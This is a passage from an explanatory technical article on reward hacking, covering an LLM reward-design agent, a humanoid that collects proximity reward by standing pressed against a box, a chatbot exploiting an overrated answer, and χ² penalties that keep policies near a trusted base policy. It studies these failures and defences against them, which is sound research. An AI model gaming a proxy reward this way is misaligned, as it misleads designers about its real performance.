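The two automatic methods performed similarly on the tabletop tasks, though only Reward Design Agent learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent followed instructions much better, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it succeeded slightly less often. Most of the benefit came from looking at the behaviour. In a separate test on the charger and package tasks, adding that step raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, and adding subtasks raised it only to 0.84.

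The alignment scores need some caution because GPT-4.1 assigned them from videos, and no people checked the ratings. Reward Design Agent selects policies that look right to another OpenAI model, while Eureka does not, so the comparison favours Reward Design Agent if the two models make the same mistakes. The search also takes a lot of computation. A humanoid task took 240 to 360 hours on a graphics processor, and a tabletop task took 20 to 40.

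This agent might have noticed the arm's 8-degree error, since it noticed a very similar failure in the paper. With an early reward, the humanoid brought the box almost to its target and then stood pressed against it for the rest of the trial, collecting reward for being close and for standing still, but never the bonus for success. GPT-5 noticed this mainly because the logged bonus stayed at zero, and it scored the subtask 0.5. But it chose to revise the subtask about hand contact instead. A later round might have dealt with the position, and the arm's task has far fewer other faults that the agent could choose to fix first.

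The success test for the charger task allows an angle error of up to 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees, so the arm's average error would pass that part of the test.

GPT-5's formulas might have prevented the mistake without anyone having to notice it. For the charger's angle, GPT-5 wrote a reward proportional to $e^{-\text{error}/0.4}$, with the error in radians. If the arm had used this term, closing the last 8 degrees would have earned 30 per cent of the reward available for the whole swing, compared with less than 1 per cent under the quadratic penalty.

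### Staying close to a trusted policy

If no reward is quite right, a designer can limit how far the learner pursues it. Laidlaw and colleagues, who judge hacking against a trusted base policy, keep the learner near the situations that arise under that policy, where the proxy still correlates with the true reward. The learner maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

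Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the policy's average proxy reward per step, with later steps discounted, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The share of time the policy spends in each situation, meaning a state and the action taken in it, is $\mu_\pi$. The $\chi^2$ divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the policy's situations, so it is very large if the policy spends much of its time in situations that are rare under the base policy.

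The reason this works takes only a few lines. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A learner can raise its proxy reward by improving either part. The most it can gain from the remainder is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

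With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and $\chi^2 = 5$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 25, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any improvement, and the true reward could have fallen by 1.25 standard deviations.

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, so it can miss large changes in what the actions cause. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step incurs little penalty, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. KL also penalizes rare behaviour less than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ does. For the chatbot with the overrated answer, the average undeserved gain is 6.9 points and the KL divergence is only 5.7, so the gain exceeds the penalty. $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 69, so with the same weight that penalty would be ten times the gain.

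The program can't calculate $\chi^2$ exactly in a large task, so it trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations from the base policy's, and uses that network's confidence to estimate how unusual each situation is. The table gives each method's median true reward at its best penalty weight, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on situations | Trained on the true reward |
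|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not trained |

The $\chi^2$ penalty prevented hacking in all five tasks. It also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. For the chatbot, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the chatbot on the "true" reward, a larger learned model, because they found that this model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

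These results are somewhat flattering, because choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid this by assuming the worst. They train the policy against whichever reward is least favourable to it among all those with the assumed correlation. For a given policy, the worst case has an exact formula, with the penalty

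$$\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}$$

The subtraction removes the part of the policy's departure needed to earn the extra proxy reward. In the example with $\chi^2 = 5$, this raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.8 to 1.0.

Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with the earlier method still visited situations the base policy never reached, because the second network had received too little training. More training considerably reduced these visits. The policies trained with Liu and colleagues' own method did best in the worst case, and their true rewards stayed competitive. But the researchers calculated the worst case without the runs that visited situations the base policy never reached, and the reward in those runs could be arbitrarily bad. They also have no principled way to choose the correlation.

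Whether the method would have prevented the arm's error depends on which policy the designer trusts. Suppose it is a PI controller that swings up quickly and stops on the target. With a discount factor of 0.97, an arm that rests 8 degrees low from the tenth step onwards spends 74 per cent of its discounted time there. If the PI controller spends 1 per cent of its time there, $\chi^2$ is at least 53. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is then more than a hundred times what the arm gains under the quadratic reward by moving more slowly and stopping short. The method would therefore have prevented the error, but a designer who already had such a controller would have little need for the learner.

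If the trusted policy were an earlier version of the learned one, which stopped 8 degrees low, the penalty would do harm. Resting on the target would then be the unusual behaviour, and the method would penalise it heavily. The method protects against too much optimisation, which was not the arm's problem.
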